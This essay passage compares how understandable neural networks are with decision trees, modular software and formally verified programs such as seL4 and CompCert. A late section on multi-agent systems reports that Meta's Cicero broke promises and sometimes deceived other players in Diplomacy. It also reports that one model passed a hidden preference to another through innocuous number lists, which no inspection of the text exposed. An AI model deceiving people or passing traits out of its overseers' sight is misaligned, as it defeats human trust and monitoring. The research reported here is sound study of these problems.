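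*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees by hand. This objection is too strong for the Pong tree, in which no path has more than 16 tests, so anyone could follow a single decision in a minute or two. Understanding the strategy that its 384 tests together produce would be much harder.

Even the path to one decision can be a misleading explanation. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use a small tree that separates one genus of orchids from the others. For one plant, the tree tests whether the flowers are fragrant, whether it has only one or two leaves, whether the flowers are large, and how its stems grow. Fragrance and stem growth are enough to settle the answer, but a reader can't tell this from the path alone. For a tree that classifies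 images of handwritten digits, they counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a single image. Each is a set of pixel values that settles the answer and includes no unnecessary pixel, and some of these sets had little in common.

Researchers have also extracted trees from models other than networks. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a single tree from a random forest that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. A random forest is a large collection of trees whose predictions are combined. The extracted tree revealed a problem with cause and effect in the forest's predictions, and a doctor confirmed the problem. They also claimed that if a tree approximates a model well, it mirrors the model's computation. This doesn't follow, because two models can give the same answers but calculate them differently, as the two lamp networks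 in the first section did for all four positions of the switches.

### Rewriting a network exactly

A tree doesn't have to be an approximation. Caglar Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) shows how to turn a ReLU network into a tree that gives the same output for every input. Once a reader knows which ReLU units are outputting zero, the rest of the network is just a weighted sum. The tree therefore tests the units one at a time, and each of its endpoints has a formula. For the lamp network that counts switches, the result is:

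```
def staircase_lamp(a, b):
    if a + b <= 0:
        return 0
    elif a + b <= 1:
        return a + b
    else:
        return 2 - a - b
```

This even returns 0 for *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, as the network does. Two units can have four combinations of on and off, but here the second can't be on while the first is off, which leaves three endpoints.

In general, a tree for *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ endpoints. Stockfish's early network has 64 units in its two small hidden layers. Each unit's output has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a tree has to distinguish three cases per unit, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰ combinations. If only one in a billion billion of these could occur, the tree would still have more than three trillion endpoints. This count leaves out the much larger first layer.

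Most of the tests would be hard to read as well. A test in one of VIPER's trees usually compares one named quantity with a threshold, while a test in an exact tree compares a weighted sum that may involve every input. Aytekin's result is good evidence that networks and trees are not different in kind, but it doesn't make a large network easier to read. VIPER's trees are small because they only need to choose good actions in situations that come up in play, and don't have to reproduce the rest of the network's behavior.

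### When a simple model does just as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should usually avoid opaque models for decisions with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If a decision tree trained to copy a diabetes model agrees with it for nine patients in ten, the tree's explanation is wrong for the tenth.

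She also argues that people rarely have to choose between accuracy and readability. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model.

Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules, which an algorithm learned from data on defendants in Florida, predict an arrest in just three cases:

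- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used and that may depend on more than a hundred pieces of information. Both are right only about two thirds of the time. COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps its formula secret, so the example doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network on a task networks are good at.

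The argument works best for tables of data where each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure, and where chance has a large effect on the outcome. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that randomness in the outcomes tends to enlarge the Rashomon set. When much of the outcome is unpredictable, a complicated model has little room to be more accurate than a simple one.

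Even for data in tables, the most accurate model is often a combination of hundreds of trees, which nobody can easily read either. The Rashomon set can also contain several simple models that give different predictions for the same person. An applicant might get a clear reason for being refused a loan under one model, even though she would have been approved under another that is equally accurate.

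Rudin's approach is much harder to apply to images, sound and text, because a single pixel or letter means very little by itself. Her group has built image classifiers that support their answers with comparisons, for example between a bird's head and a similar head in a training photograph. But these classifiers use a neural network to determine what counts as similar.

### Text, dungeons and common sense

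In 2016, researchers could still reasonably hope that readable programs could compete with networks at predicting text. Veselin Raychev, Pavol Bielik and Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich built Deep3, which learned decision trees for predicting the next element of JavaScript or Python code. The tests in these trees were short programs that moved around the code to find the parts relevant to the prediction. Deep3 often did better than the other methods of its time.

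The same researchers then applied the idea to predicting text one character at a time. Their system learned a short program that chose which earlier characters to use, then counted how often each character had followed similar contexts in the training data. People could read and edit the program, and could make the system forget a document by subtracting its counts. There is no equally simple way to make a neural network forget a document.

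On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the system needed about 1.6 bits per character, where fewer bits mean better predictions. That was about the same as some neural networks from a few years earlier, but the best networks in 2016 needed only about 1.3. In 2019 a transformer called Transformer-XL reached 0.99, about 0.6 bits fewer than the system. Over a passage of 100 characters, that difference means the transformer gives the correct text a probability about a billion billion times higher. Language models have improved greatly since then, and no readable program of this kind has kept up with them.

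Hand-written programs stayed ahead of neural networks for longer in NetHack. In this 1987 dungeon game, every game has a new map, death is permanent, and a huge number of rules govern monsters, food and magic items. Researchers entered both conventional programs and neural networks in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. The winner, AutoAscend, was a conventional program made up of strategies for tasks such as fighting, eating and exploring. Its median score was almost three times that of the best neural network, though no entry came close to finishing the game.

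Networks later narrowed the gap, partly by learning from the readable program. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained on records of AutoAscend's games, and improved it through further play. With one type of character it scored more than 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a network. On the BALROG benchmark, published late that year, the best general-purpose language model made less than 2% of the possible progress in NetHack. The models of 2026 are much better at long tasks, so that figure is no longer a good guide to what language models can do.

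AutoAscend had an advantage because NetHack is a conventional program with written rules, which players had spent decades documenting. Cyc's developers had to write the rules themselves. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by recording it as statements in formal logic, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Over four decades, his teams spent around 2,000 person-years on it and entered about 30 million statements.

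In principle, Cyc is as readable as a program of its size can be. It can list the statements that led to an answer, and its developers can correct any of them. In an often-told story about an early version, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved, because it had a rule that people have no electrical parts and it treated the razor as part of him. Anyone can understand this mistake, and a developer could fix it by adding a statement about tools.

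But there was always another statement to add. A person who read one every ten seconds would need about 46 years of full-time work to read all the statements in Cyc. Developers also had to divide the statements into thousands of contexts, since what is true in a novel may be false in a hospital. They wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs because general logical inference was too slow. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, sold it for uses such as finding patients for medical studies, but published few results on public tests. It is therefore hard to measure how far Cyc fell behind language models, though they can clearly answer a much wider range of ordinary questions.

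### Code that a language model found

The most recent approach uses an opaque neural network to write a readable program. In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model proposes changes to a short function and a conventional program runs and scores each version. The versions with the best scores go back into the language model's prompt as examples to improve on. Nobody has to understand or trust the language model, because the scoring program tests everything it proposes.

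One of FunSearch's results concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four attributes with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are, for each attribute, either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such three. For a version of the game with eight attributes, mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 cards, and FunSearch produced a program that builds one of 512.

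The programs were short enough for people to learn from. In the code for a related problem with 12 attributes, the researchers noticed that the solution treated the attributes as four groups of three, and that rotating the attributes within any group left it unchanged. Nobody had programmed the system to look for this symmetry. The researchers then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry and found a larger solution, which improved a general lower bound on the size of cap sets. They would have had much more trouble noticing the pattern in a network's weights.

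Another of FunSearch's programs packs items of different sizes, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A common rule is to put each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. DeepMind's researchers explained that the new program does this only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise it chooses a bin with more space, to avoid leaving small gaps that no later item will fill.

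In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez found that LLM-written programs for this problem were largely opaque even to specialists, although anyone could read the code. The formulas combined several powers and ratios with no obvious purpose. The readable code helped the researchers, but they still had to work out an explanation themselves by studying how the programs behaved. They then wrote simpler rules that worked better on these problems and were easier to apply to others.

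DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve (2025), can change whole programs rather than single functions. One of its products decides which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. It gives every machine with enough room a score:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and *m* is the fraction of its free memory. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more otherwise, so they favour machines where the job would use the same fraction of free processing capacity and free memory. On a machine where the job needs a quarter of both, the score is −2.5. On a second machine, where it needs half the free processing capacity but only an eighth of the free memory, the score is about −4.9. Choosing the first machine makes it less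 likely that memory will sit idle because no processing capacity is left to use it.

In the published code, the variables for *c* and *m* are called `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, names that suggest what is left over after the job starts rather than what the job takes. A reader who trusted the names would misunderstand the formula, but could correct the mistake by reading the line above.

Google reported that this rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It had also considered a neural network for the job, but chose the formula because, by the company's own comparison, the formula performed better and was easier to understand and debug. The opposite happened with Stockfish. One plausible reason for the difference is that Google's formula needs only a few quantities, all with clear meanings. Rudin would expect a simple model to do well in such a case.

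Some of AlphaEvolve's other discoveries are easy to check but hard to explain. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can verify the new method with algebra, but it consists of a long list of coefficients that doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a language model while it searches for a solution. One of the problems they tried, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. The best human solution was a step function with 51 steps, and TTT-Discover found a slightly better one with 600. The program that produced it is readable,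 but the solution itself is a list of numbers found by automatic search, much like the weights of a small network.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a more general program. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Sometimes they asked for a program that would search for one good solution, and sometimes for a program that would build a solution of any size. The second kind of program can't just store a list of numbers, because it has to work for sizes that nobody has tried. In a few cases, mathematicians could read the pattern from such a program and prove that it always works.

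## Modular design in software and in neural networks

The Linux kernel is too long for anyone to read in full, but its developers can still work on it because they divide it into modules. A module hides its inner workings from the rest of the system, which can use it only in a limited set of ways, called its interface. For example, a program opens a file by passing its name to the kernel's `open` call, whether the file is on a hard disk, a memory stick or another computer.

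### Ten modules of ten

If a system has 100 parts and any two might affect each other, someone who wants to understand it has 100 · 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to consider. Suppose its designers group the parts into ten modules of ten, and the modules affect each other only through their interfaces. Each module has 45 pairs of parts inside it, and there are 45 pairs of modules, so the total falls to:

10 · 45 + 45 = 495

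A programmer who maintains one module has to consider its 45 internal pairs and the interfaces of the other nine modules. The reduction is greater in larger systems. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, but only 4,995 remain if the designers group the parts into modules of ten and then group the modules in tens as well. As long as modules interact only through their interfaces, the work of understanding a program grows roughly in proportion to its size rather than to the square of its size, which is the best general answer to the growth claim.

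Few real systems have such clean divisions. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained why rougher divisions can still help. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If three equal cubicles in one room start at 14, 20 and 26 degrees, they will all be close to 20 after a few hours, almost regardless of the temperature next door. Over several days the rooms affect each other too, but by then one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. Simon suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure.

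He also used an example of two watchmakers to explain why such structure is common. Their watches have 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the phone rings. One watchmaker puts each watch together in a single run. The other first makes stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups, so he loses only a few minutes' work when the phone rings. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time they add a part, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as the second. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, which is still too slow for him to stay in business.

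### An index program divided two ways

Designers also have to decide where to put the boundaries. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line, and sorts the results alphabetically, so that people can look up a line by any of its words. From the line "modules hide decisions" it produces:

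- decisions modules hide
- hide decisions modules
- modules hide decisions

The obvious division has one module for each step, such as reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing the result. These modules share tables in memory, so each depends on details like how tightly the characters are packed. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and only that module depends on the storage format. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 5. He called this principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision that someone may later want to change.

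| Change to the program | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | all | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | all | 1 |
| Store the rotated lines instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | at least 2 | 1 |

Parnas thought the second version was easier to understand as well as to change. In the first version, someone who reads the printing module also has to learn why the other modules built their tables as they did. But he called this his "subjective judgment", and a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so the example can't show how much information hiding helps in a program with millions of lines. He also found a mistake in his own design. The rotation module's interface specified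 a particular order for the rotations, which no other module needed and which ruled out some simpler designs.

Parnas noted that the two versions could be identical after translation into machine code. If a trained network is like a compiled program, as Olah suggests, it may have a modular description even if no modules are visible in its weights.

### What gets past an interface

An interface can also give a false impression of what a module does. This Python function is supposed to find the middle value in a list:

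```
def middle_value(numbers):
    numbers.sort()
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

For the list 15, 11, 19, the function correctly returns 15. But it also leaves the caller's list in the order 11, 15, 19, which programmers call a side effect. If those were the temperatures at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m., another part of the program will report that it was 11 degrees at 9 a.m. Neither the function's name nor its result shows that the list has changed, so the maintainer of the other part could spend hours looking for the bug in the wrong place.

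Other parts of a system can also come to depend on behaviour that an interface doesn't guarantee. In 2010 a new version of a standard Linux function for copying memory garbled the sound in Adobe's Flash player. The function's documentation had always ruled out using it when the source and destination overlapped. Flash did so anyway, and this worked as long as the function copied from front to back.

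Researchers can measure how far a change to one part of a program might spread. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack and colleagues recorded which source files call functions in which others, then followed the chains of calls. If file A calls B and B calls C, a change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect two, and a change to A could affect only A. That makes six of the nine possible effects, or 67%. They called this percentage the propagation cost.

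They compared versions of Linux and Mozilla with about 1,700 files each. Mozilla was a web browser that Netscape had developed in-house before making its code public in 1998. Its propagation cost was about 17%, so a change to a typical file could affect around 290 files. For Linux it was about 5%, or around 90 files. Later that year Mozilla's developers reorganised the code, and its propagation cost fell below 3%. The comparison with Linux is hard to interpret because a browser and an operating system do different jobs. But the drop within Mozilla suggests that much of the interdependence was accidental in Brooks's sense. The measure counts only function calls, so it would miss a shared variable or the mismatch behind the CrowdStrike crash.

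### Climate models and fuzzy modularity

Climate models have separate modules for things like the atmosphere, oceans and ice, but they are still hard to understand. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) notes that they have more than a million lines of code and that no individual scientist fully understands one. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand such models by analysing their parts, partly because of what they call fuzzy modularity. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models*, fuzzy modularity comes from complex interactions between modules and makes errors hard to trace to particular modules or assumptions.

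*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) explains how ordinary scientific practice makes the modules of a climate model depend on one another. Models can't represent every droplet in a cloud, so scientists use adjustable numbers to stand for processes that are too small or too poorly understood to simulate. Many of these numbers have no clear physical meaning. Scientists judge each number's value by how the whole model behaves, such as its average cloud cover in the tropics, while holding the others fixed. This tends to make errors in different modules cancel out. Suppose a cloud module makes the simulated planet two degrees too cold, and somebody tunes the sea-ice module until the overall temperature is right. If a colleague later corrects the cloud module, the model becomes two degrees too warm, and the correction appears to be a mistake.

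O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing Errors in Climate Model Intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists regularly trace errors to particular parts of a model, using their knowledge of the physics. He thinks Lenhard and Winsberg's scepticism is either unjustified or too broad. A recent case supports him. The American model CESM2 predicted more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, which was above the likely range, and it made the last ice age much too cold. Jiang Zhu and colleagues swapped older cloud modules into the model one at a time and traced the problem to the newer ones. In 2022 they reported that removing an inappropriate limit on ice particles in clouds, and calculating cloud processes in smaller time steps, lowered the predicted warming to about four degrees.

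They could do this because the model had modules to swap. Module boundaries are therefore useful even when they are fuzzy, although each test required running the whole model rather than inspecting one module. The tuning that Lenhard describes also resembles neural network training, in which a program adjusts every weight according to how well the whole network performs.

### Looking for modules in trained weights

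A network could have modules that nobody designed. Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for them in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link between two units. They then used software to divide the units into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups, much like Simon's rooms. For comparison, they did the same with copies of each network with shuffled weights.

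The trained networks usually divided into groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than their own shuffled copies, so training had made them more modular than chance would. But a network can divide more cleanly than its shuffled copies and still have many connections between its groups. Satvik Golechha and colleagues used a similar method in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (2025) and described the groups in ordinary trained networks as highly enmeshed.

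A group of closely linked units also may not have a single job. A programmer who needs to add numbers in two places writes one addition function and calls it twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse parts in a similar way. They trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, and it learned largely separate weights for each pair, so someone who wanted to understand or correct it would have to do the work twice. Superposition is another obstacle, because a unit that takes part in several unrelated features may belong to several modules at once.

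Simon's watchmakers need to build in stable groups of parts because an interruption destroys unfinished work. Training adjusts all the weights together and loses nothing between steps, so it gains no such advantage from building in stages and might not produce clean modules. A different pressure did produce modules in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), in which Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson simulated the evolution of small networks that recognised patterns. The networks rarely became modular when selected only for performance, but usually did when selection also penalised connections. Ordinary training penalises connections little or not at all.

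### Experts that aren't experts in anything

Many large language models do have visible divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several networks called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. In Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, each of the 32 layers has eight experts and uses two for each token. If the experts specialized in subjects such as biology or law, as their name might suggest, the router's choices would explain a lot about how the model works.

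Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral checked whether experts specialised by topic in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) and found no obvious pattern. The router used the experts in nearly the same proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics articles. Its choices had more to do with the form of the text; for instance, it tended to send the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts. Developers divide models this way to save computation, since most of the weights go unused for any one token. They usually train the router to spread the work evenly among the experts, and nothing in that process favours divisions that make sense to people.

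In other models, the experts specialize more clearly. OLMoE, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2024, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. Some of its experts handled far more than their share of the text from scientific papers or code. But knowing an expert's specialty would explain little about how it works. One expert in Mixtral has about 176 million weights, many times more than AlphaGo's entire policy network.

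### Making a network keep things apart

Developers can train a network to have modules instead of hoping that they will emerge. Filan and colleagues penalized links between groups of neurons during training, and their simplest type of network became more modular with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues found that such a penalty also led to smaller circuits that overlapped less, although they worked with small models.

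Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a more direct method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Normally every training example can change every weight. With gradient routing, developers label some examples and allow each kind to change only certain weights. In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then reconstructed the images. The researchers reserved one half of the list for the digits 0 to 4 and the other half for 5 to 9. A second network that was given only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits but not the others.

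The same idea could let developers remove dangerous knowledge. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia, steered what it learned about biology into a reserved set of weights, and then deleted those weights. Retraining the model to recover this knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a method that suppresses knowledge once training is finished. The method also handled mislabelled articles better than leaving biology out of the training data did. The model needed roughly 5% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

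In FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, organisations can each train an expert on their own private data. Others can then combine the experts they want into one model. This is close to how programmers use modules, since people can add or remove an expert without seeing the data it was trained on.

These methods use much less compute than OpenAI's sparse models, but they achieve less. They control where a network stores particular knowledge, but the weights reserved for it are as hard to interpret as any others. Developers who delete the biology module have to test whether any biology knowledge is left, because they can't tell by inspecting the remaining weights.

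### Several models that exchange text

Engineers can also make a system modular by building it from several complete models that communicate in a form people can read. Meta's Cicero (2022) played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planning program chose Cicero's moves and the moves Cicero should try to get the other player to make. It passed both to a language model, which wrote a message to match. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice as much as the average human player. Anyone who knew the notation could read the moves that Cicero's planner passed to the language model, whereas AlphaGo's separate networks passed only numbers to its search.

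Some people argue that AI developers should generally build systems this way, connecting many narrow models with ordinary code instead of training one model to do everything. Engineers can record what passes between the models, test each on its own task, and replace one that misbehaves. A model trained only to transcribe speech is also unlikely to learn how to break into computers. K. Eric Drexler developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job.

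Developers have tended to merge separate networks into one, often for good reasons. OpenAI's first voice assistant used one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. The text in the middle was easy to inspect, but it left out the speaker's tone and any background noise, and the version with GPT-4 took 5.4 seconds on average to respond. In 2024 OpenAI replaced all three with a single model, GPT-4o, which took about a third of a second. AlphaGo's developers also merged its policy and value networks, which raised its playing strength by around 600 Elo points.

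A text interface between language models can also fail to carry information they need. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues attributed about a third of the failures in systems of cooperating language models to how the models interacted. In one case, a model had the information that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't pass it on, so its partner kept trying to log in with the wrong details. People can find such a fault by reading the messages, much as they can find a mismatch between two functions.

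Text can also carry information that no reader notices. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned an animal. The preference didn't transfer when the two models started from different weights, and the second model was trained on the text rather than just given it as input. Even so, inspecting everything that crosses an interface may not reveal everything that one model has passed to another.

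Many systems of this kind run several copies of one general model, rather than a set of narrow models, and give each copy different instructions, such as "you are the tester". Each copy has a limited job but all the model's abilities.

### Whether understandable parts make an understandable whole

Wentworth, who questioned whether logic and probability models are easier to interpret than networks, argued more generally in 2022 that understandable parts don't necessarily make an understandable whole. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for the processor, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. He also understands how these pieces connect, but he still doesn't understand what goes on inside a trained network. He thinks the same is true of safety, since an inspector could confirm that every logic gate in a computer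 was behaving properly without knowing whether the program running on it was malicious.

The conclusion is right, and conventional programs support it too. Each step of the Collatz program is simple, yet nobody knows whether the program always stops, and the stairwell's button and timer fail only in combination. Cicero's parts could fail in a similar way. Its language model was trained to write messages that matched the current plan, but its planner could change the plan later, so Cicero could make a sincere promise and then break it. In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park and colleagues describe games in which Cicero did this, and others in which they consider its deception premeditated.

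But most of the steps in Wentworth's example are successes. Engineers combined transistors into circuits that add, combined those circuits into processors, and put Python on top. At every level, someone designed an interface that lets people ignore the level below, so a Python programmer can add two numbers without thinking about voltages. Linux also depends on transistors, and its maintainers understand the parts they work on. People stop understanding the system at the last step, where training set the weights and nobody designed an interface between the network's parts.

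People who hope to supervise AI by splitting up its work argue that engineers can choose arrangements that remain understandable, as they do with other complicated machines. This is a good point about systems that people assemble, but it helps less with an existing network, because its parts are already connected and researchers can only look for boundaries that happen to be there.

A person can also understand a whole without understanding its parts. In Simon's building, anyone can predict the final temperature without following the heat through each partition, much as MACSYMA's users can predict its answers. A network might have useful regularities of this kind, and the search for large-scale patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend depends on such regularities existing.

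Wentworth's argument is most damaging to plans that divide a network into many small pieces and assume that explaining each piece will explain the whole. He mentions the idea of hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one circuit each. Even if they all succeeded, someone would still have to find out which of the 49,995,000 pairs of circuits had important interactions, unless the circuits fell into groups with weak links between them.

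## Proving properties of programs and networks

Dividing a program into modules reduces how much anyone has to understand at once. A mathematical proof can settle a question about the whole program, for every possible input, even if nobody understands all of it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, use a line of C to explain how this differs from testing:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
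```

A tester who tries *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, then *x* = 8 and *y* = 16, runs every part of the line and sees nothing wrong. But the program divides by zero if *x* is −1 and *y* is 0. Proving that it never divides by zero would require showing, among other things, that *y* can't be 0 when *x* is less than *y*. That isn't true, so the proof fails at that step, which shows where the bug is.

### From specification to checker

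Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The verifiers also need a mathematical model of the programming language, so that `x/y` has an exact meaning for every pair of numbers. They then write the proof, usually with a lot of help from software, and another program checks that each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

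A proof checker can be small even if the proof is long. Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker for their own proof would need only a few hundred lines of code. Someone who trusts those lines doesn't have to read the proof or the program.

She does have to read the specification, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The `middle_value` function in the previous section could meet a perfect specification of its result and still cause trouble, because the problem was its effect on the caller's list.

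### 7,500 lines of C

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It leaves drivers and other services to ordinary programs, so it needs only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, compared with 40 million lines in the Linux kernel. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that 7,500 of the lines of C do exactly what their specification requires.

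The team described the kernel at three levels. The most abstract description covers only what the kernel does. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to choose any program that is ready. A more detailed description, based on a Haskell prototype, gives the exact rule that the program with the highest priority runs first and programs with equal priority take turns. The third level is the C code, which applies that rule efficiently. The team proved that the detailed description allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract description allows everything in the detailed one.

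The proof had 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of C it covered. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that it would fill 3,500 pages. No one on the team could keep all of it in mind. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half. In the last stage of the proof, the team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automatic analysis.

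The people who wrote the proof still had to understand the kernel extremely well. They spent much of their time finding and stating invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. The proof is more helpful to people who come later, because they can rely on the abstract description and ignore the C, though that description is also long, at about 4,900 lines.

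People who change the kernel also have to update the proof. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, they wrote it in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that much of the proof relied on, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Parnas and Simon described this difference between changes that stay inside one part of a system and changes that affect the rest.

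The 2009 proof covered only a single-processor version and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. Klein and colleagues also warned that a correct kernel isn't necessarily secure, since "secure" needs its own definition and depends on the whole system, including its users. A later paper by the same group, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and added proofs about access and information flow.

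The proofs now have 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years, although people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is striking because the same people wrote both kinds of code.

### Where the remaining bugs are

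Outsiders have also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared it with ten unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions gave different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong.

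In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a standard compiler, treated 1 as greater than 255 for certain small integer types.

CompCert also had bugs, but they were outside the proof or in its assumptions. Six were in unverified code. Two others came from the model of the processor, which left out the limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. After the developers extended the verified part, Yang and colleagues ran Csmith on the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations, though they had found some in every other compiler they tested.

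This doesn't prove that CompCert had no bugs left. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a test generator can stop finding bugs because its biases leave parts of the compiler untested. But Csmith had the same biases when it found mistranslations in all the other compilers, so the comparison is still good evidence for proof.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16.

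| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 | A specification didn't guarantee that each request runs only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and the unverified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined for comparison had many protocol bugs. The bugs in the verified systems came from connecting code, specifications and tools that typically had only a few hundred lines, so verification had left people a much smaller area to search. These bugs were often mismatches between two parts, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike crash.

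### The argument over unread proofs

For a long time, many computer scientists doubted that proving properties of programs was possible or worthwhile. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. They come to trust it as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. The paper argued that nobody will do this with proofs about programs, because they are long and dull, and concluded that such proofs are worthless unless people can read and understand them.

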